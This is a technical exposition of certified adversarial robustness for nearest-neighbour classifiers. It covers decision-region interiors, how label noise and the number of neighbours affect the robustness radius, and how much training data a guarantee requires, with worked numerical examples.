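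Protection against such data poisoning needs a separate proof, and a vote among several neighbours helps. If k = 5 and all five neighbours agree, two inserted points can displace at most two of them, so the original label still wins by at least three votes to two. With k = 1, a single well-placed point can always change the label. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) derives guarantees for k-NN and for a related rule that takes a vote among all training points within a fixed distance. The guarantees also cover backdoor attacks, in which someone manipulates the training data so that a hidden trigger in an input later controls its label. In the experiments, both rules had stronger guarantees than the best certified defences of the time.

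Proofs about poisoning can be incomplete in the same way as proofs about perturbed inputs. Li, Wang and Wang (*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, 2023) note that existing methods could certify only some of the robust predictions and were inconclusive for the rest. Their method can also show that a prediction is not robust, by finding an alteration to the training set that changes the prediction.

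## Why are points deep inside a class region easier to protect?

A certificate applies to one trained classifier and one input, so we can't use it to predict before training which inputs a method will be able to protect. The geometry of the classes allows a rough prediction. An input far from the edge of its decision region has a large robustness radius because an attacker must move it at least that far to change its label. A classifier built from data locates the edge only approximately, so an input must lie even deeper in the region to be guaranteed the same radius.

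### The interior of a decision region

The r-interior of a decision region is the set of points in the region that are at least r away from every point with a different label. The robustness radius ρ(f, x) of a classifier f at x is the distance from x to the points outside its decision region, so it is at least r exactly when x is in the r-interior of that region.

*Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024) uses the geometric term "erosion" for the r-interior, the part of a region left after removing a layer of thickness r from its edge. Eroding a region by r and then by s gives the same set as eroding it once by r + s, provided the input space contains the straight line between any two of its points. Inputs near a deep point are also protected. If x has radius 0.3, every input within 0.1 of x has a radius of at least 0.2, since otherwise an attacker could go from x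 through that input to another label by moving a total distance of less than 0.3.

An input at distance exactly r from the decision boundary belongs to the r-interior, but an attacker who can move it by exactly r may still change its label. In the running example, where inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = x, the Bayes classifier g switches to label 1 at 0.5. The input 0.4 has radius 0.1, so it belongs to the 0.1-interior. An attacker who can move it by any amount below 0.1 fails, but one who can move it by exactly 0.1 reaches 0.5 and succeeds. Counting this input as robust or not doesn't change the share of robust inputs, because a single input has probability zero here. The choice can matter more for irregular sets. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that attaching a closed ball to every point of a set can produce a set that is not Borel, and Borel sets are the ones to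 which probability theory ordinarily assigns probabilities. Open balls avoid this problem by leaving out the points at distance exactly r.

Theorem 3.2 in the 2018 paper by Wang and colleagues applies the geometry to the Bayes classifier g. Suppose η(x′) > 1/2 at every point x′ less than r away from x. Then g labels all these points 1, including x itself. Any point that g labels 0 is therefore at least r away from x, so ρ(g, x) ≥ r. If η(x′) < 1/2 at all these points instead, the same argument works with the labels exchanged.

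The converse is almost true. If ρ(g, x) ≥ r, then η is either at least 1/2 at every point closer than r to x or below 1/2 at every such point. The two statements differ only where η is exactly 1/2, since g outputs 1 there by convention. In the running example with r = 0.1, the interior is [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], which holds 80% of the data. The other 20% is the boundary susceptibility of Zhang and colleagues.

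The proof uses η at every point the attacker can reach, but η has no meaning at inputs that never occur. Suppose every input lies either in [0, 0.3], with label 0, or in [0.7, 1], with label 1. A classifier can switch labels anywhere in the gap without losing accuracy. If it switches at 0.31, the input 0.3 has a radius of only 0.01, whereas a switch at 0.5 gives every input a radius of at least 0.2. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) removes the ambiguity by giving each point outside the support the Bayes label of the closest point inside it. In this example, that rule puts the switch at 0.5.

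The classifier with the lowest adversarial risk may have a different boundary from the Bayes classifier, so the Bayes regions may not be the right ones to erode. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that the two boundaries are close when the perturbations are small. For Euclidean perturbations and a smooth Bayes boundary, the gap is at most a constant times r in any bounded part of the space. If the Bayes boundary has corners, the gap is at most a constant times √r. Both results require η to cross 1/2 at a definite rate.

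The constants depend on the distribution, so the theorem is of little help when r is large. In the running example, the better classifier at large radii is the constant one, which has no boundary.

### Why a learned rule needs more room

The Bayes classifier uses η, while a learned rule is built from only n training points. The effect of this limitation is easiest to see when labels have no noise. Wang and colleagues gave a bound for this case in the slides for the 2017 talk. Suppose x lies in the (2r + t)-interior of a region where every label is the same, and at least one training point is within t of x. Then the 1-NN rule has a robustness radius of at least r at x.

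If an attacker moves x to x′, a distance of less than r, a training point within t of x is still within r + t of x′. The nearest neighbour of x′ is at least that close to x′, so it is within 2r + t of x. Every training point that close to x has the same label, so the prediction stays the same.

The expected share of inputs with radius at least r is then at least the share in the (2r + t)-interior, minus the average probability that no training point falls within t of an input. Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the label switches from 0 to 1 at 0.5 without noise. With n = 200, r = 0.1 and t = 0.02, the interior is [0, 0.28] and [0.72, 1]. The average probability that no training point falls within t is about 0.0004, so the theorem guarantees that the expected share of inputs with radius at least 0.1 is at least about 56%. For the Bayes classifier, the share is 80%.

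Much of this difference comes from the proof, which assumes a training point near x but nothing about the surroundings of x′. If every x′ within the attacker's reach also has a training point within t, the nearest neighbour of x′ lies within r + t of x. A margin of r + t is then enough, and the (r + t)-interior holds 76% of the data. It is therefore better to centre the neighbourhood on x′, as Wang and colleagues did in the 2018 definition.

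### Where a vote is accurate

When labels are noisy, a single neighbour is unreliable, so the rule has to take a vote among several. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2014), in *Rates of Convergence for Nearest Neighbor Classification*, had already shown where such a vote agrees with the Bayes classifier. They were interested in accuracy, so their analysis does not consider perturbed inputs.

The main tool is the probability radius r_p(x), the radius of the smallest ball around x that holds a share p of the data distribution. The k nearest neighbours of x usually fill a ball that holds a share of about k/n, so p ≈ k/n gives the size of the neighbourhood whose labels decide the prediction. The share of 1s among k random labels typically differs from its expected value by an amount of order 1/√k, so a majority is reliable only if the expected share differs from 1/2 by some margin Δ of that order.

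Chaudhuri and Dasgupta define the effective interior of the label-1 region as the set of points x in the support for which

- η(x) > 1/2, and
- the average of η over the ball B(x, s) is at least 1/2 + Δ for every s ≤ r_p(x).

The definition for label 0 is symmetric, and the points in neither interior form the effective boundary. Inside the effective interior, η can vary a lot as long as its averages stay on the correct side of the decision threshold, which is why its smoothness far from the boundary has little effect on nearest-neighbour accuracy.

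Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, k-NN disagrees with the Bayes classifier on a share of inputs no larger than δ plus the share in the effective boundary. The theorem uses

p = (k/n) / (1 − √((4/k) ln(2/δ))) and Δ = √((1/k) ln(2/δ)), with Δ capped at 1/2.

If x is in the effective interior, k-NN can disagree with the Bayes classifier at x only if the neighbours are unusually far away or their labels are unusually unrepresentative. The ball of radius r_p(x) should contain np training points on average, somewhat more than k. The probability that it contains k or fewer is at most e^(−kγ²/2), where γ = 1 − k/(np). If it contains more than k, the neighbours come from a ball where the average of η is at least 1/2 + Δ. The probability that their labels miss the expected average by Δ or more is at most 2e^(−2kΔ²). The formulas for p and Δ make the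 sum of these probabilities smaller than δ², and Markov's inequality then gives the statement about the share of inputs.

For δ = 0.05, a vote among 369 neighbours from about 4,600 training points gives p = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1. In the running example, η is a straight line, so its average over a symmetric interval equals its value at the centre. The effective interior is therefore [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1], and the theorem limits disagreement with the Bayes classifier to 25% of inputs. The 0.1-interior covers the same intervals only because η rises by 0.1 over a distance of 0.1. The effective interior excludes the strip around 0.5 because votes there are close, while the 0.1-interior excludes it because another label is nearby.

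A better proof would not remove the difficulty near the boundary. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta also proved that k-NN disagrees with the Bayes classifier with at least a fixed probability, the same for every distribution, wherever the average of η over the voting neighbourhood is within 1/√k of 1/2. For 369 neighbours in the running example, this applies to inputs within about 0.052 of the boundary.

Points deep inside a region also need much less data to classify. Balsubramani, Dasgupta and colleagues (2019), in *An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification*, measure this with the "advantage" of a point x. They consider balls around x in which the likelier label keeps its lead at every smaller radius. For each ball, they multiply the share of the data it contains by the square of the lead (the probability of the likelier label minus the probability of the other). The advantage is the largest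 such product. Their rule, which chooses k separately for each input, is likely to agree with the Bayes classifier at x once the number of training points exceeds a constant times 1/advantage, apart from a logarithmic factor.

In the running example, the best ball around 0.8 is [0.6, 1], with p = 0.4 and a lead of 0.6, so the advantage is 0.144. At 0.51, the best ball is [0.02, 1], where the lead is 0.02 and the advantage is about 0.0004. By this bound, an accurate prediction at 0.51 takes more than 360 times as much data as one at 0.8.

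### The strict interior

Robustness requires the vote to be right at every input the attacker can reach. As Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri point out, a rule can be accurate at a typical input and still fail somewhere nearby. Suppose each of 99 neighbours has label 1 with probability 0.6. The majority is wrong only about 2% of the time. But if the attacker can reach 20 inputs whose sets of neighbours do not overlap, the probability that at least one vote is wrong, which is enough for the attack to succeed, is about one third. So the number of neighbours has to grow faster than accuracy alone would require.

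Wang and colleagues adapted the effective interior to this requirement. The r-robust (p, Δ)-strict interior for label 1 is the set of points x in the support such that

η(x″) > 1/2 + Δ for every x′ closer to x than r and every x″ in B(x′, r_p(x′)).

For label 0, the condition is η(x″) < 1/2 − Δ. The attacker moves the input to x′, and one of the voting neighbours of x′ might lie at x″. If p and Δ are 0 and the data have no isolated points of positive probability, then r_p is 0 and x″ is always x′, so the definition reduces to the condition in Theorem 3.2.

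The allowance r covers the perturbation. The attacker's budget determines r, so it is the same at every input and does not depend on the amount of data. Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's effective interior has no such allowance.

The allowance r_p(x′) is needed because some of the neighbours that vote on x′ may lie across the boundary even when x′ is on the correct side. It is the radius around x′ that contains a given share of the data, so it is small where data are dense and large where they are sparse.

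The margin Δ allows for random variation in the labels. If η is 0.51 throughout the neighbourhood, label 1 is more likely at every point, but a vote among 99 neighbours will often pick the other label. A larger k reduces the margin required for a reliable vote, but it also includes neighbours from farther away, which increases r_p.

Chaudhuri and Dasgupta's 2014 definition requires the average of η over each ball to have a clear majority. Wang and colleagues call their interior "strict" because they require a clear majority at every point of the ball. This condition implies the weaker one, so every x′ that is in the support and within the attacker's reach lies in the effective interior. With enough neighbours, k-NN then has a robustness radius of at least r throughout the strict interior, with high probability over the training data.

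Averages could probably support a similar guarantee, since a vote depends only on how many neighbours have each label. Balsubramani and colleagues proved a version of their accuracy theorem that holds for all points of the support at once, provided the family of balls in the space is not too complex, which is true in Euclidean space. So if every point at distance less than r from x is in the support and has a large enough advantage, their rule gives all of these points the Bayes label and has a robustness radius of at least r at x.

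### A worked example

Take η(x) = x on [0, 1] again, with r = 0.1, p = 0.1 and Δ = 0.1. Inputs are uniform, so an interval of length 0.1 holds a tenth of the data, and r_p(x′) = 0.05 except very close to 0 and 1. An attacker can move x down by almost 0.1, and the neighbours can lie up to 0.05 lower still. For label 1, η must exceed 0.6 even at those neighbours, so x − 0.15 ≥ 0.6, or x ≥ 0.75. By symmetry, the strict interior is [0, 0.25] and [0.75, 1], which is 50% of the data.

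| Allowances in force | Interior | Share of data | Strips removed by the latest allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 0.5) and [0.5, 1] | 100% | none |
| r = 0.1 | [0, 0.4] and [0.6, 1] | 80% | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| r and r_p = 0.05 | [0, 0.35] and [0.65, 1] | 70% | 0.35 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.65 |
| r, r_p and Δ = 0.1 | [0, 0.25] and [0.75, 1] | 50% | 0.25 to 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.75 |

The input 0.62 is in the 0.1-interior, so the Bayes classifier is robust there. But an attacker can move it to 0.53, where the voting neighbourhood is [0.48, 0.58]. Some of those neighbours are on the side where label 0 is more likely, so the allowance r_p excludes 0.62. The input 0.7 passes this test. If an attacker moves it to 0.61, the neighbourhood is [0.56, 0.66], where label 1 is more likely throughout, but η is only 0.56 at the lower end, which is too close to 1/2 for Δ = 0.1.

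If we required a clear majority only on average, as in the 2014 definition, the interior would be [0, 0.3] and [0.7, 1]. So the pointwise condition excludes another 10% of the data from the interior in this example.

The width of the strip that Δ removes depends on how quickly η moves away from 1/2. If η rose half as fast, from 0.25 at one end to 0.75 at the other, the strip would be 0.2 wide on each side and the strict interior would hold only 30% of the data. If the labels had no noise and switched at 0.5, the strip would vanish and the strict interior would hold 70%.

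With more data, k can grow while k/n shrinks, so both r_p and Δ tend to zero and the strict interior grows towards the 80% of the Bayes classifier. The strip from 0.4 to 0.6 remains no matter how much data there is. Of the three sources of fragility, the distribution accounts for r, and the finite sample accounts for r_p and Δ.

Even an ideal classifier mislabels some examples in the interior. The Bayes label is correct for 87.5% of examples in the strict interior, so a classifier that matches the Bayes label there has an astuteness of at least 0.4375, compared with 0.64 for the Bayes classifier.

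### Predicting a guarantee and certifying an input

We could calculate these intervals only because we chose η and μ ourselves. With real data both are unknown, and we can't determine from a sample whether a given input lies in the interior unless we add assumptions. In *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, Barber (2020) studied confidence intervals for η(x) that are valid for every distribution. If no single input has positive probability, the average length of such a confidence interval has a lower bound that does not depend on the sample size.

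For example, suppose η is 0.8 everywhere, so every input is far from any boundary. By Barber's formula, a 90% confidence interval still has an average length of at least 0.75. Any interval inside [0, 1] that is longer than 0.5 contains 1/2, so it can't establish which label is more likely. The intervals are this long because no input occurs twice in the sample, so labels from a constant η of 0.8 look the same as labels from a function that is 1 at a finely scattered 80% of inputs and 0 at the rest. With the second function, every input is extremely close to points with the other label.

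Assuming that η is smooth rules out such functions and makes narrow intervals possible, but Balsubramani and colleagues observe that nobody can determine the smoothness of η from samples. Their adaptive rule instead enlarges a ball around the input until the labels inside have a statistically clear majority, and outputs "don't know" if no ball has one. A predicted label is evidence of a clear majority around that input, but it isn't a certificate, because the rule might output something different at a nearby point.

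The strict interior therefore predicts where a guarantee is likely to hold, but certifying a given input requires the trained classifier. For nearest neighbours, the exact radius can be computed from the stored points alone, without η or μ. This radius can be larger or smaller than the strict interior predicts. Suppose a trained k-NN rule in the running example switches labels once, at 0.52. Its radius at 0.7 is 0.18, which is above 0.1 even though 0.7 is outside the strict interior. If an unlucky sample moves the switch to 0.7, the radius at 0.75 is only 0.05, even though 0.75 is inside the strict interior.

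## How do label noise and the number of neighbours change the radius?

The guarantee for the strict interior assumes that k is large enough for a reliable vote. If the labels are noisy and k stays fixed, collecting more data shrinks the robustness radius towards zero, even at inputs far from the other class.

Suppose inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the true label is always 1, but labelling errors turn one training label in ten into a 0. Then η(x) = 0.9 everywhere, so the Bayes classifier always outputs 1 and its radius is infinite. Among 1,000 training points, about 100 have a flipped label, and the nearest of these is about 0.005 away from a typical input. The 1-NN rule outputs 0 at that point, so an attacker can change the prediction by moving the input there. With 10,000 training points, about 1,000 are flipped, and the average distance falls to 0.0005.

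About 82% of all inputs have no flipped point within 0.01 when there are 100 training points, compared with about 14% when there are 1,000 and practically none when there are 10,000.

A vote among three neighbours is wrong less often, because at least two of the three labels must be flipped, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. But the attacker can choose among many sets of three. On a line, the k nearest neighbours are always k consecutive training points, so 1,000 training points between 0 and 1 give about 1,000 different votes, of which about 28 are wrong. Consecutive sets share two of their three points, so wrong votes tend to occur together and form about 16 separate stretches where the rule outputs 0. The nearest stretch is about 0.03 away on average. With 10,000 points, there are about 160 stretches and the average distance is 0.003.

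### The theorem for a fixed k

Theorem 3.1 of Wang and colleagues shows that the same thing happens for every fixed k and in any number of dimensions. It makes three assumptions about an input x in the support:

- The data distribution μ has a density.
- η(x) lies strictly between 0 and 1.
- η is continuous in a neighbourhood of x.

Under these assumptions, the robustness radius of k-NN at x converges to 0 in probability as n grows.

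The inputs must have a density so that no single input occurs repeatedly. If one did, all nearby inputs would be classified using the same training points. Wang and colleagues note that a density along a lower-dimensional surface is enough, which matters for data such as images that may fill only a small part of the input space.

The slides for the 2017 talk by Wang and colleagues give a short proof for k = 1. With enough data, any small ball around x contains two training points u and v with different labels. Each training point is its own nearest neighbour, so 1-NN gives u and v different labels, and one of these must differ from the label of x.

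When k is larger, a single flipped point isn't enough to change a vote. The proof in the 2018 paper therefore looks for a place where all k neighbours have the same label:

1. Choose m small balls that do not overlap, all within distance ε of x and each with positive probability.
2. Take n large enough that every ball probably contains at least k training points. The k nearest neighbours of a ball's centre then lie inside that ball.
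3. Because the balls do not overlap, no two centres share a neighbour, and their votes are independent.
4. If η is at least a in all the balls, the k neighbours of a given centre all have label 1 with probability at least a^k. The probability that this happens at none of the m centres is at most (1 − a^k)^m, which is tiny when m is large.
5. By the same argument, the k neighbours of some other centre probably all have label 0.

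The rule gives these two centres different labels. Both are within ε of x, so the radius at x is at most ε.

In the example with 10% flipped labels and k = 3, all three labels of a set are flipped with probability 0.001, so it takes about 4,100 balls to find such a set with 98% probability. A wrong majority is enough to change the label, and finding one would take only about 145 balls. The proof can use more balls than necessary because it only has to show that some sufficient n exists. For any k that does not grow with n, a^k is positive, so a large enough m always works.

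In the running example with η(x) = x, the assumptions hold at every input except 0 and 1. At 0.8, the Bayes classifier has a radius of 0.3, but the radius of k-NN tends to 0 for any fixed k.

Noise-free labels give the opposite result, as in the earlier bound for 1-NN. Wang and colleagues also proved that if η equals 1 at every point that could vote after an attack, any fixed k gives a radius of at least r once n is large enough. The limiting radius is therefore discontinuous in the noise, since randomly flipping even one label in a million changes it from its ideal value to zero.

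### Why accuracy survives

The classical result on accuracy is much more favourable to small k. Cover and Hart proved in 1967 that, with unlimited data, the error rate of 1-NN is at most 2R*(1 − R*), where R* is the error rate of the Bayes classifier. In the example with flipped labels, R* = 0.1, so the bound is 0.18. This bound is exact here because 1-NN makes an error when either the test label or the neighbour's label is flipped, but not both. 1-NN is therefore 82% accurate, compared with 90% for the Bayes classifier.

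When the noise varies between inputs, the 1-NN error can be lower than the bound. With η(x) = x, the Bayes classifier has an error rate of 1/4 and the bound is 0.375, but 1-NN has an error rate of 1/3 in the limit.

The following table shows how k affects accuracy and distance in the example with 10% flipped labels. The distances are approximate averages from an input near the middle of the interval to the nearest place where the rule outputs 0.

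| k | Probability that a vote is wrong | Accuracy with unlimited data | Distance with 10,000 points | Distance with 1,000,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 82.0% | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| 3 | 0.028 | 87.8% | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
| 5 | 0.0086 | 89.3% | 0.011 | 0.00011 |
| 9 | 0.0009 | 89.9% | 0.12 | 0.0012 |

With nine neighbours, accuracy is within 0.1 percentage points of the Bayes classifier's. The distance to a wrong vote is about 240 times as large as with one neighbour, but using 100 times as much data divides that distance by 100.

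For k = 3, the regions with the wrong label cover about 2.8% of the interval regardless of n. More data only divides them into smaller and more numerous pieces. Accuracy depends on their total size, so it stays about the same, but the radius shrinks because the nearest piece is closer. A small random change to the input rarely changes the label because the pieces cover so little of the interval, but an attacker who knows the training data can find one nearby.

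Accuracy approaches the Bayes level as long as k grows without limit and k/n goes to 0, a standard result that *Topics in Random Matrices and Statistical Machine Learning* (2018) reviews. This condition allows k to grow arbitrarily slowly, but such slow growth isn't enough for robustness.

### How soon noise matters

Theorem 3.1 describes a limit, and in high dimensions it can take a very large amount of data to get close to it. The distance to the nearest flipped point shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), so halving it takes twice as much data in one dimension but about 1,000 times as much in ten.

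Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, proved a version with an explicit sample size for every classifier that fits its noisy training labels exactly. The 1-NN rule does this, but a vote among three or more neighbours usually overrides some of the flipped labels.

Suppose N balls of radius r/2 cover the support, and each training label is flipped with probability ν. If the number of training points n is at least (8N/ν) log(2N/δ), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the adversarial risk at radius r is at least 1/4. This risk is the share of inputs that an attacker can move, by at most r, to a point where the classifier's output differs from the input's noise-free label.

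Ten balls are enough to cover the interval [0, 1] when r = 0.1. With 10% of labels flipped and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies once there are about 4,800 training points. This threshold is loose here, because with 1,000 training points nearly every input already has a flipped point within 0.1.

The required sample size is impossibly large for images because the number of balls grows exponentially with d. For a cube with the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, that number has hundreds of digits. Paleka and Sanyal proved that no theorem covering all classifiers that fit noisy labels exactly can avoid this exponential growth. When inputs are uniform on a high-dimensional sphere, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels exactly and still be vulnerable at almost no inputs. However, that classifier need not be 1-NN, which always assigns a point's flipped label to its whole Voronoi cell.

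Label noise harms neural networks much sooner than the theorem predicts. In early experiments that Paleka and Sanyal discuss, networks trained on 50,000 MNIST digits became clearly more vulnerable as the share of flipped labels rose. They suggest that the effect is amplified by the networks' inductive biases, their tendency to learn some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2026 result by Peng and Yang that fitting the training data exactly can be suboptimal even under small attacks.

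Which labels are wrong also matters. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, mistakes by human labellers harmed robustness less than uniformly random flips at the same rate. Nearest neighbours could show a similar difference if people mostly mislabel ambiguous inputs, because η would then be very close to 1 deep inside a class region, and the nearest wrong label would usually be near the boundary. Theorem 3.1 would still apply wherever η is below 1, but it might take an enormous amount of data before the radius shrank noticeably.

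### How many neighbours restore the radius

Theorem 3.3 of Wang and colleagues shows that k-NN recovers the robustness of the Bayes classifier if k grows fast enough. For a failure probability δ and a margin Δ that may shrink as n grows, there are constants C₁ and C₂ such that the following holds. If

k ≥ C₁ √(dn log n + n log(1/δ)) / Δ and p ≥ (k/n)(1 + C₂ √((d log n + log(1/δ))/k)),

then with probability at least 1 − 3δ, k-NN has a robustness radius of at least r at every point of the r-robust (p, Δ)-strict interior, where all potential voters favour the same label by more than Δ. If Δ and p both go to zero and η is sufficiently regular, the strict interior approaches the region where the Bayes classifier has radius r.

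The proof relies on uniform convergence, which means that sample averages are close to their expected values for a whole family of sets at once. Here the family consists of all balls in the input space. Two facts have to hold for every ball:

- The number of training points in the ball is close to what its probability predicts. The k nearest neighbours of any point x′ are then within r_p(x′), the distance that the strict interior allows for.
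- The number of training points in the ball with label 1 is also close to what we would expect. If η exceeds 1/2 + Δ throughout the ball, most of the neighbours in it have label 1.

If x is in the strict interior for label 1, every x′ at distance less than r from x is the centre of such a ball, so the rule outputs 1 there.

The bound must hold for every ball at once, because an attacker can search for a place where the vote fails. There are infinitely many balls, but two balls that contain the same training points produce the same vote. In d dimensions, balls can pick out at most (n + 1)^(d+1) different subsets of the n training points. For 10,000 points in the plane, this limit is about 10¹², far fewer than the 2^10,000 possible subsets.

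For n = 10,000 and d = 2, √(dn log n) is about 430, whereas log n is only about 9. The requirement divides 430 by Δ, which is at most 0.4 when 10% of labels are flipped, so k must be at least about 1,070 before constants. With the constants from the full version of the theorem and δ = 0.05, the required k exceeds the number of training points, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this sample size. Wang and colleagues considered a k of this order too high for practical use, since it requires larger samples and longer running times, and proposed a 1-NN rule with a pruned training set instead.

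### The range that the 2018 paper left open

One theorem covers a constant k, and the other covers a k of at least order √(dn log n). Wang and colleagues left the range between these as an open problem and asked whether such a high k was necessary.

Counting the possible votes shows that it isn't. If each of k neighbours has label 1 with probability above 1/2 + Δ, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2kΔ²). There are at most (n + 1)^(d+1) possible votes, so the probability that any of them fails is at most (n + 1)^(d+1) e^(−2kΔ²). This is below δ when

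k ≥ ((d + 1) log(n + 1) + log(1/δ)) / (2Δ²).

So k only needs to be of order d log n / Δ². The table compares the old and new requirements on k for data in the plane, with δ = 0.05 in the new formula and the constant left out of the old one.

| Training points | Margin Δ | 2018 condition, √(dn log n)/Δ | Counting all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1,073 | 96 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 4,292 | 1,532 |
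| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 13,141 | 139 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 52,565 | 2,223 |

With 10% of labels flipped, 96 neighbours are enough to make every vote in the plane correct with 95% probability. With 100 times as much data, the number needed rises by only 43.

The 2018 proof supports a k of this smaller order. Its last step requires the margin, Δk/n, to exceed a sampling error of order √(k/n) × √(d log n/n). This holds once √(k/n) exceeds a multiple of √(d log n/n)/Δ, which means k must be of order d log n / Δ². The theorem instead requires k/n, rather than its square root, to exceed a multiple of √(d log n/n)/Δ. Since k/n is smaller than its square root, the theorem is still true, but it requires far more neighbours than the proof does.

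Work on k-NN regression, which estimates η itself by averaging the neighbours' labels, leads to the same order. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (Jiang, 2017) bounds the error of this average at all inputs simultaneously. When k is at least of order log n, the error is at most a term of order √(log n / k) plus the amount by which η varies within the neighbourhood. Earlier uniform results, some from the 1970s and 1980s, applied only in the limit as n goes to infinity.

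If the average is within Δ of η everywhere, k-NN gives the Bayes label wherever η is more than Δ away from 1/2. Jiang does not discuss attacks, but it follows that an attacker cannot change the label if η is more than Δ above 1/2 at every point the attacker can reach, or more than Δ below 1/2 at every such point.

Jiang's theorem assumes that the noise has the same distribution at every input, but the noise in a 0/1 label depends on η(x). Its constants are also so large that, for 10,000 points in the plane and δ = 0.05, it requires at least 90,000 neighbours.

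*Revisiting local regression* (Bettinger, Portier and Saumard, 2026) removed the first limitation and greatly reduced the second. It allows the noise to vary with the input, and its k-NN theorem also covers data without a bounded range. The theorem requires k ≥ 8 log(4(2n + 1)^(d+1)/δ), which is 273 neighbours in the same case. The paper's general bound on the noise in local averages also gives the 96 neighbours in the table, because it covers all balls at once in the same way.

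Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri showed that k must grow faster than log n for k-NN to approach the ideal radius for every distribution, which leaves little of the open range at the lower end. A fixed multiple of log n can be enough when Δ is fixed, as with uniform label flips. But when η passes gradually through 1/2, inputs closer to the boundary have smaller margins, and protecting them requires a larger multiple.

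### The cost of a larger vote

Using more neighbours than necessary shrinks the strict interior, because the neighbours that vote lie farther from the input. Suppose 10,000 training points are uniformly distributed on a unit square. A circle that holds 96 of them has a radius of about 0.055, while a circle that holds 1,073 has a radius of about 0.185. To guarantee a robustness radius of 0.1, an input has to be about 0.155 from the other class with 96 neighbours and about 0.285 with 1,073. With k = n, the classifier gives every input the same label.

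The best amount of smoothing also depends on the size of the attack. Zhang and colleagues studied a classifier that divides the space into cells of width h and fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell. If η changes at most in proportion to distance, the best h under attacks of size r is of order √r or n^(−1/(d+2)), whichever is larger. In regression, the attack term is of order r instead of √r, so classification needs more smoothing.

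Each change of label makes nearby inputs vulnerable. Suppose η rises above 1/2 on an interval of width h on a line and then falls back. There, η exceeds 1/2 by at most order h, so ignoring the interval lowers accuracy by at most order h². Giving the interval its own label makes a share of inputs of order r vulnerable. Ignoring the interval is therefore better when h is much smaller than √r.

The same widths give a rough idea of a suitable k, although their classifier is not k-NN. With 10,000 uniform points on the unit square, the width needed for accuracy alone is of order 0.1, and a square of that width holds about 100 points. An attack of size 0.04 raises the width to 0.2, which corresponds to about 400 neighbours. These figures leave out constant factors.

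## How densely must the data cover a region for the guarantee to hold?

When labels are noisy, k-NN must take a vote among many neighbours, which requires many training points near the input. Without noise, one close neighbour is enough. From here on, we assume that every input has a single true label, so η is either 0 or 1 wherever data occur. The robustness radius of 1-NN then depends only on the positions of the training points.

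### Covered ground and empty gaps

Let D be the distance from an input x to the nearest place where the other class can occur. Suppose first that data fill the space around x, and that every point within D of x has a training point at most τ away. As the earlier noise-free bound for 1-NN showed, a margin of r + τ is then enough for a radius of r, so

ρ(f, x) ≥ D − τ.

No amount of data can cover an empty gap between the classes. If an attacker moves x to a point x′ in such a gap, the nearest training point may be far from x′ even though there is one within τ of x. The triangle bound still applies, because the nearest same-class point is at most τ from x and the nearest other-class point is at least D away. It gives

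ρ(f, x) ≥ (D − τ)/2,

or about half the distance to the other class's data. The half is unavoidable in general. If x is itself a training point and the only other-class point lies at distance D, 1-NN switches labels exactly halfway between them.

For example, let the inputs be uniform on [0, 1] with the label switching from 0 to 1 at 0.5, and let τ = 0.03. The input 0.8 has D = 0.3, so its radius is at least 0.27. If there is instead no data between 0.3 and 0.7, the input 0.7 is 0.4 away from the other class, and its guaranteed radius is (0.4 − 0.03)/2 = 0.185. With many training points, 1-NN switches labels near 0.5, so the true radius at 0.7 is close to 0.2.

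The covering condition is stricter than necessary deep inside a region. If the attacker moves x a distance δ to x′, the other class is still at least D − δ from x′, so the label can change only if no same-class training point is closer than D − δ. With D = 0.3, a point 0.1 from x needs a same-class training point within 0.2, while a point 0.25 from x needs one within 0.05. A hole in the middle of a region therefore doesn't affect the guarantee unless it reaches almost to the boundary.

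### How many training points this takes

Let q be the share of the data distribution that lies in the ball of radius τ around x. Each training point misses this ball with probability 1 − q, so all n miss it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Reducing that probability to 0.1% takes about 6.9/q training points. For a given q, this number is the same whether the inputs have two coordinates or two thousand. If a cluster holds 0.01% of the data, for example, it takes about 69,000 training points to have a 99.9% chance that at least one falls in it.

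The number of dimensions matters because it affects q. For inputs spread uniformly over a unit cube, q is the volume of a ball of radius τ if x is at least τ from the cube's faces. The table gives the sample sizes for τ = 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.1%.

| Dimension d | Share of data within 0.1 of x | Training points to cover x alone | Training points to cover the whole cube (grid argument) |
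|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.031 | 220 | 2,800 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 1,650 | 91,000 |
| 5 | 0.000053 | 131,000 | 145 million |
| 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 27 billion | 47 quadrillion |

Part of the increase comes from keeping τ at 0.1. Typical distances between points in a cube grow roughly as √d, so 0.1 is a much stricter requirement in ten dimensions than in two. If τ grows in the same proportion, to 0.22, covering x in ten dimensions takes 8.7 million points instead of 27 billion. Halving τ to improve the guarantee still multiplies the required n by 2^d.

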